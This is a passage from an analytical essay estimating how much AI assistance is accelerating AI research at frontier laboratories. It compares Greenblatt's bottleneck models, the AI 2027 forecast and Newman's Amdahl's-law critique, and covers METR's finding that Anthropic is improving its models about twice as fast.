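Agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of an agent doesn't need years of training and can read every experiment log at once. Trammell thinks replacing human researchers with machines could therefore cause a large one-time jump in P. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

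After the jump, the outcome depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with the number of agents, it does not hold research back. If P grows more slowly than the number of agents but faster than technology in general, progress can still accelerate without limit, but it takes longer to do so. If P grows more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

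Economists have hardly studied which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. A laboratory could run this experiment on itself more easily than most firms.

### Deliberate delays

Laboratories may also choose to use new models more slowly than they could. Anthropic has unilaterally decided to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, meaning research to make AI more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, attributes this account to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026.

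Waiting to adopt new models reduces a laboratory's gains more when models arrive more often. Suppose each new model would raise the laboratory's research output by 20% over the previous one. If a model arrives every two months, waiting two weeks to adopt it reduces the average gain over those two months to about 15%. If models arrive every six months, the average gain with the same delay is still over 18%.

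A fixed two-week wait also does little to slow the long-run trend, because it delays every model equally. METR estimates that agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a laboratory that is always two weeks behind uses agents with time horizons about 8% shorter than it otherwise would. The effect would be larger if the late start on each model also delayed the next one, and smaller if staff used the two weeks to test the new model and plan how to reorganize around it.

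## How static estimates compare with measured progress at AI laboratories

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI was speeding up progress at the leading laboratories by 15 to 20%. Seven months later, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The figures are uncertain and cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the bottleneck reasoning behind the lower estimate. People had already argued about that reasoning in 2025, when they had little more than forecasts to rely on.

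### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecast AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or additional computing power. It then estimated how much AI would speed them up. The table shows its median figures for the last three steps.

| Step | Years for people alone | Speedup at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI that outdoes the best coders to one that outdoes the best AI researchers | 3.4 | 5 |
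| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 | 25 |
| From there to an AI much better than people at all mental work | 95 | 250 |

People alone would need about 117 years for these steps. Dividing each step by its speedup cuts the total to 1.8 years.

Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require nearly every part of the work to go faster. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and Newman expected some of these tasks to be hard to automate. He added that most evidence of rapid progress came from neat, self-contained coding problems, which may be the easiest work to automate.

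Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule out slow tasks, because an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it can do the best researcher's whole job, including the parts hardest to automate. He compared this with pure mathematics, which also involves many activities. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would presumably speed up mathematics more than 1,000-fold. Greenblatt thought the serious limit on AI research was computing power for experiments, but that even this limit may be flexible. He guessed that the best employees at AI companies get about ten times as much out of their computers as the median employee.

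Newman accepted that his argument had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But he still expected a long period in which AI was too bad at some activities for faster or more numerous agents to help. For example, many fast agents might be worth little if they chose bad experiments. He also suggested that a laboratory might take time to adopt models that were already good enough. Greenblatt thought AI 2027's speedups were too high and its estimates of how long people working alone would take were somewhat too long.

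Amdahl's law does not limit a laboratory where AI does everything at least as well as people, but laboratories in late 2026 have not reached that point, so the law still applies to them. AI 2027 itself estimated the speedup for 2025 at only 1.03 to 1.3 times.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report, to which Newman and Greenblatt both contributed, describes four ways that automation might go. In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research and each improvement speeds up the next. In the "fizzle" model, AI's share also grows, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating. In the Amdahl model, the tasks AI can't do limit the overall pace. In the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so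 research may go very fast while still depending on them.

The workshop's participants disagreed about which was most likely, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance. People who expect slow progress attribute AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard to a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress see acceleration, but those who expect slow progress suspect that the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

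### From faster engineering to faster progress

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that the 1.6-fold engineering speedup described earlier makes overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, their work is only one input to better algorithms, and better models come from larger training runs and more data as well as better algorithms.

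The post doesn't give the intermediate figures, but they can be reconstructed from a Redwood Research post from later that month, in which Greenblatt put the speedup at 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all of the staff's work. If the same relationship holds, an engineering speedup of 1.6 implies a researcher uplift of about 1.44.

The next step converts labor to research speedup with Greenblatt's exponents:

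research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the researcher uplift and C is the computing power available for experiments, each relative to what it would have been without AI. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. Doubling labor alone raises it 1.46-fold, and doubling computing power alone raises it 1.37-fold. Speeding up researchers without adding computing power still helps, because they can choose experiments more carefully or design them to use less computing power.

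The last step allows for larger training runs. If research accounts for a share a of AI progress and training runs keep growing at their old rate, then

overall speedup = a × research speedup + (1 − a)

Greenblatt's later post sets a at about two-thirds.

| Quantity | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.60 |
| All of the researchers' work | 1.44 |
| Research, with computing power unchanged | 1.22 |
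| Overall AI progress | 1.15 |

At this level of uplift, the exponents hardly matter. As the labor exponent rises across its plausible range, from 0.3 to 0.7, the overall speedup increases only from 1.08 to 1.19.

The labor exponent matters far more for larger uplifts. With an exponent of 0.55, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.75 times faster. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 with that exponent, 3.7 with 0.7, and 21 with 0.3. In the AI 2027 forecasters' model, it takes about 8. Anthropic had claimed in April that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff had estimated that uplift at about fourfold in a survey, so the claim implied that doubling would take an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this claim. In his model, a 40-fold uplift would make progress 5.4 times faster, and would only double it if the labor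 exponent were about 0.25.

The formula also assumes that extra labor can make up for scarce computing power fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same weights, research on unchanged computing power could never exceed 2.2 times its old pace. Overall progress would then stay below 1.9 times its old pace, however fast the researchers became. Greenblatt thinks his formula is more accurate for increases of less than about 30-fold, but nobody has tested it at a laboratory where AI does much of the work.

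The same steps turn a static bottleneck estimate into a forecast of overall progress. If coding took half the week and became eight times faster, the static estimate would be an uplift of 1.78, which implies an overall speedup of 1.25. If coding became instantaneous, the overall speedup would still be only 1.31.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's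 internal systems or its unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

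Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. Ramez Naam had raised a similar doubt about Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam calculated that the model was above Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Anthropic had been catching up with OpenAI. Greenblatt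 questioned whether that analysis meant much.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a part in late 2025. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

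Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

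### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic published its own assessment in a risk report in August. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

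The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

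METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic intended as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

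METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey cited in that report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic and METR were much closer on the facts, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about how to describe a number very close to two.

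### Working backward from doubled progress

While Greenblatt worked forward from the speed of engineers, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts with METR's result and infers the uplift that researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

If training runs keep growing at their old rate, research must more than double in pace for overall progress to double. It must be 2.5 times as fast if it used to account for two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if it accounted for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra then assumes that labor and experiment computing matter equally, which gives labor an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift is the square of the research speedup, or 4 to 9.

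The table shows how much this depends on the exponent.

| Labor exponent | Research 2 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find. Laboratories used to keep a steady pace by adding people and computers every year. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of people still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall.

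The size of this correction depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose the old pace required 50% more research input each year, and research now runs at 2.5 times that pace. With Cotra's exponent, the uplift needed would rise from 6.3 at the start to about 11 after six months and 21 after a year. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, so AI has probably not had to sustain the whole increase for a full year. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

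Cotra notes that the estimate is close to the uplift of about 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. The agreement is weak support, because METR has found that people struggle to estimate uplift accurately, and the staff may again be thinking of their current mix of tasks. Suppose coding took half the week before AI and still does. If this week's work would have taken 12 times as long without AI, the true uplift is about 4.8.

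The range of METR's estimates matters even more than the exponent. The next table applies Greenblatt's formulas to several of these estimates, assuming AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each.

| METR's estimate of acceleration | Overall speedup due to AI | Research speedup needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.48 | 2.0 |
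| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.08 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.52 | 3.28 | 8.7 |

The main estimate implies an uplift a little below Cotra's range, before correcting for ideas getting harder to find. The all-developer figure implies an uplift of about 2, below the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from code output. The public data do not rule out an uplift of 10, but one that large would require METR's higher estimates, a low labor exponent or a large correction for ideas getting harder to find.

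### What could explain the gap

METR's figure is much higher than Greenblatt's, probably in part because models have improved since April. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the length of tasks that agents can complete more than tripled between April and October. Greenblatt wrote his first estimate before Anthropic announced Mythos, and according to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

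But METR's 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025, including the months before Greenblatt's estimate. If AI had raised the pace by only 20% until April and nothing else had changed, progress over the next six months would have had to run at 2.6 times the old rate to bring the average to 1.9. Either AI's contribution rose very steeply after April, or it was already larger in April than Greenblatt thought, or something else sped up progress in the earlier months.

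Something other than AI's help could have sped up progress, since a new training method can do so even if AI had no part in inventing it. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April, Greenblatt expected much of Mythos's improvement to come from larger or better initial training.

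Reorganized work may also have contributed, although Greenblatt had considered it. He thought the engineering speedup had risen from 1.4 to 1.6 in the first three months of 2026 because of better models, better tools, wider use, and people learning to work differently. He did not say how much each had added. The gap between his estimate and METR's therefore does not measure what a forecaster misses by assuming that the workflow stays fixed.

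A fairer comparison is with the static limit of 1.31, which assumes that coding took half the week and that AI helps with nothing else. METR's main estimate implies a speedup from AI of 1.72, well above that limit. If that estimate is right, AI must also have sped up other work, removed some of it, improved the choice of experiments, or led the company to buy more computing power for experiments. The all-developer estimate implies a speedup of 1.32, almost exactly the limit. Whether Anthropic has exceeded the static limit therefore depends on which companies' models METR includes.

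Wrong exponents cannot explain the whole gap. Greenblatt's higher estimate of researcher uplift in April was 1.55. Even if computing power never held research back and all progress came from research, overall progress would have been only 1.55 times faster, not 1.72. So if METR's main estimate is right, the uplift had grown since April, Greenblatt had underestimated it, or the laboratory was also using more computing power for experiments than it otherwise would have.

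Tadepalli argues for more computing power. If researchers and their computers both became 2.5 times as productive as on the old trend, research would go 2.5 times faster and overall progress would double. The uplift needed would then fall from 5.3 to 2.5, about the same as Kwa's estimate. METR's finding about training compute does not necessarily rule this out, because Tadepalli is discussing the computers that run experiments.

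Progress may also have been concentrated on tasks that are easy to score. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and agents are most useful in research when a program can check the result. Agents could therefore help Anthropic raise test scores quickly while doing much less for abilities that are hard to test. If those abilities made up half of the progress that matters and kept improving at their old pace, progress that was 1.9 times as fast on the tests would be only 1.45 times as fast overall. Epoch AI's finding that agents could not match a training method invented by people is consistent with this, although it covered only a few models and one research problem.

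The public evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributed. Anthropic might be able to tell from its internal records, and has proposed to publish some of the relevant figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The computing figures would help test Tadepalli's explanation if they showed how much went to experiments each month. Anthropic would also have to report how teams using the same model performed before and after they changed how they worked to show what reorganization added.
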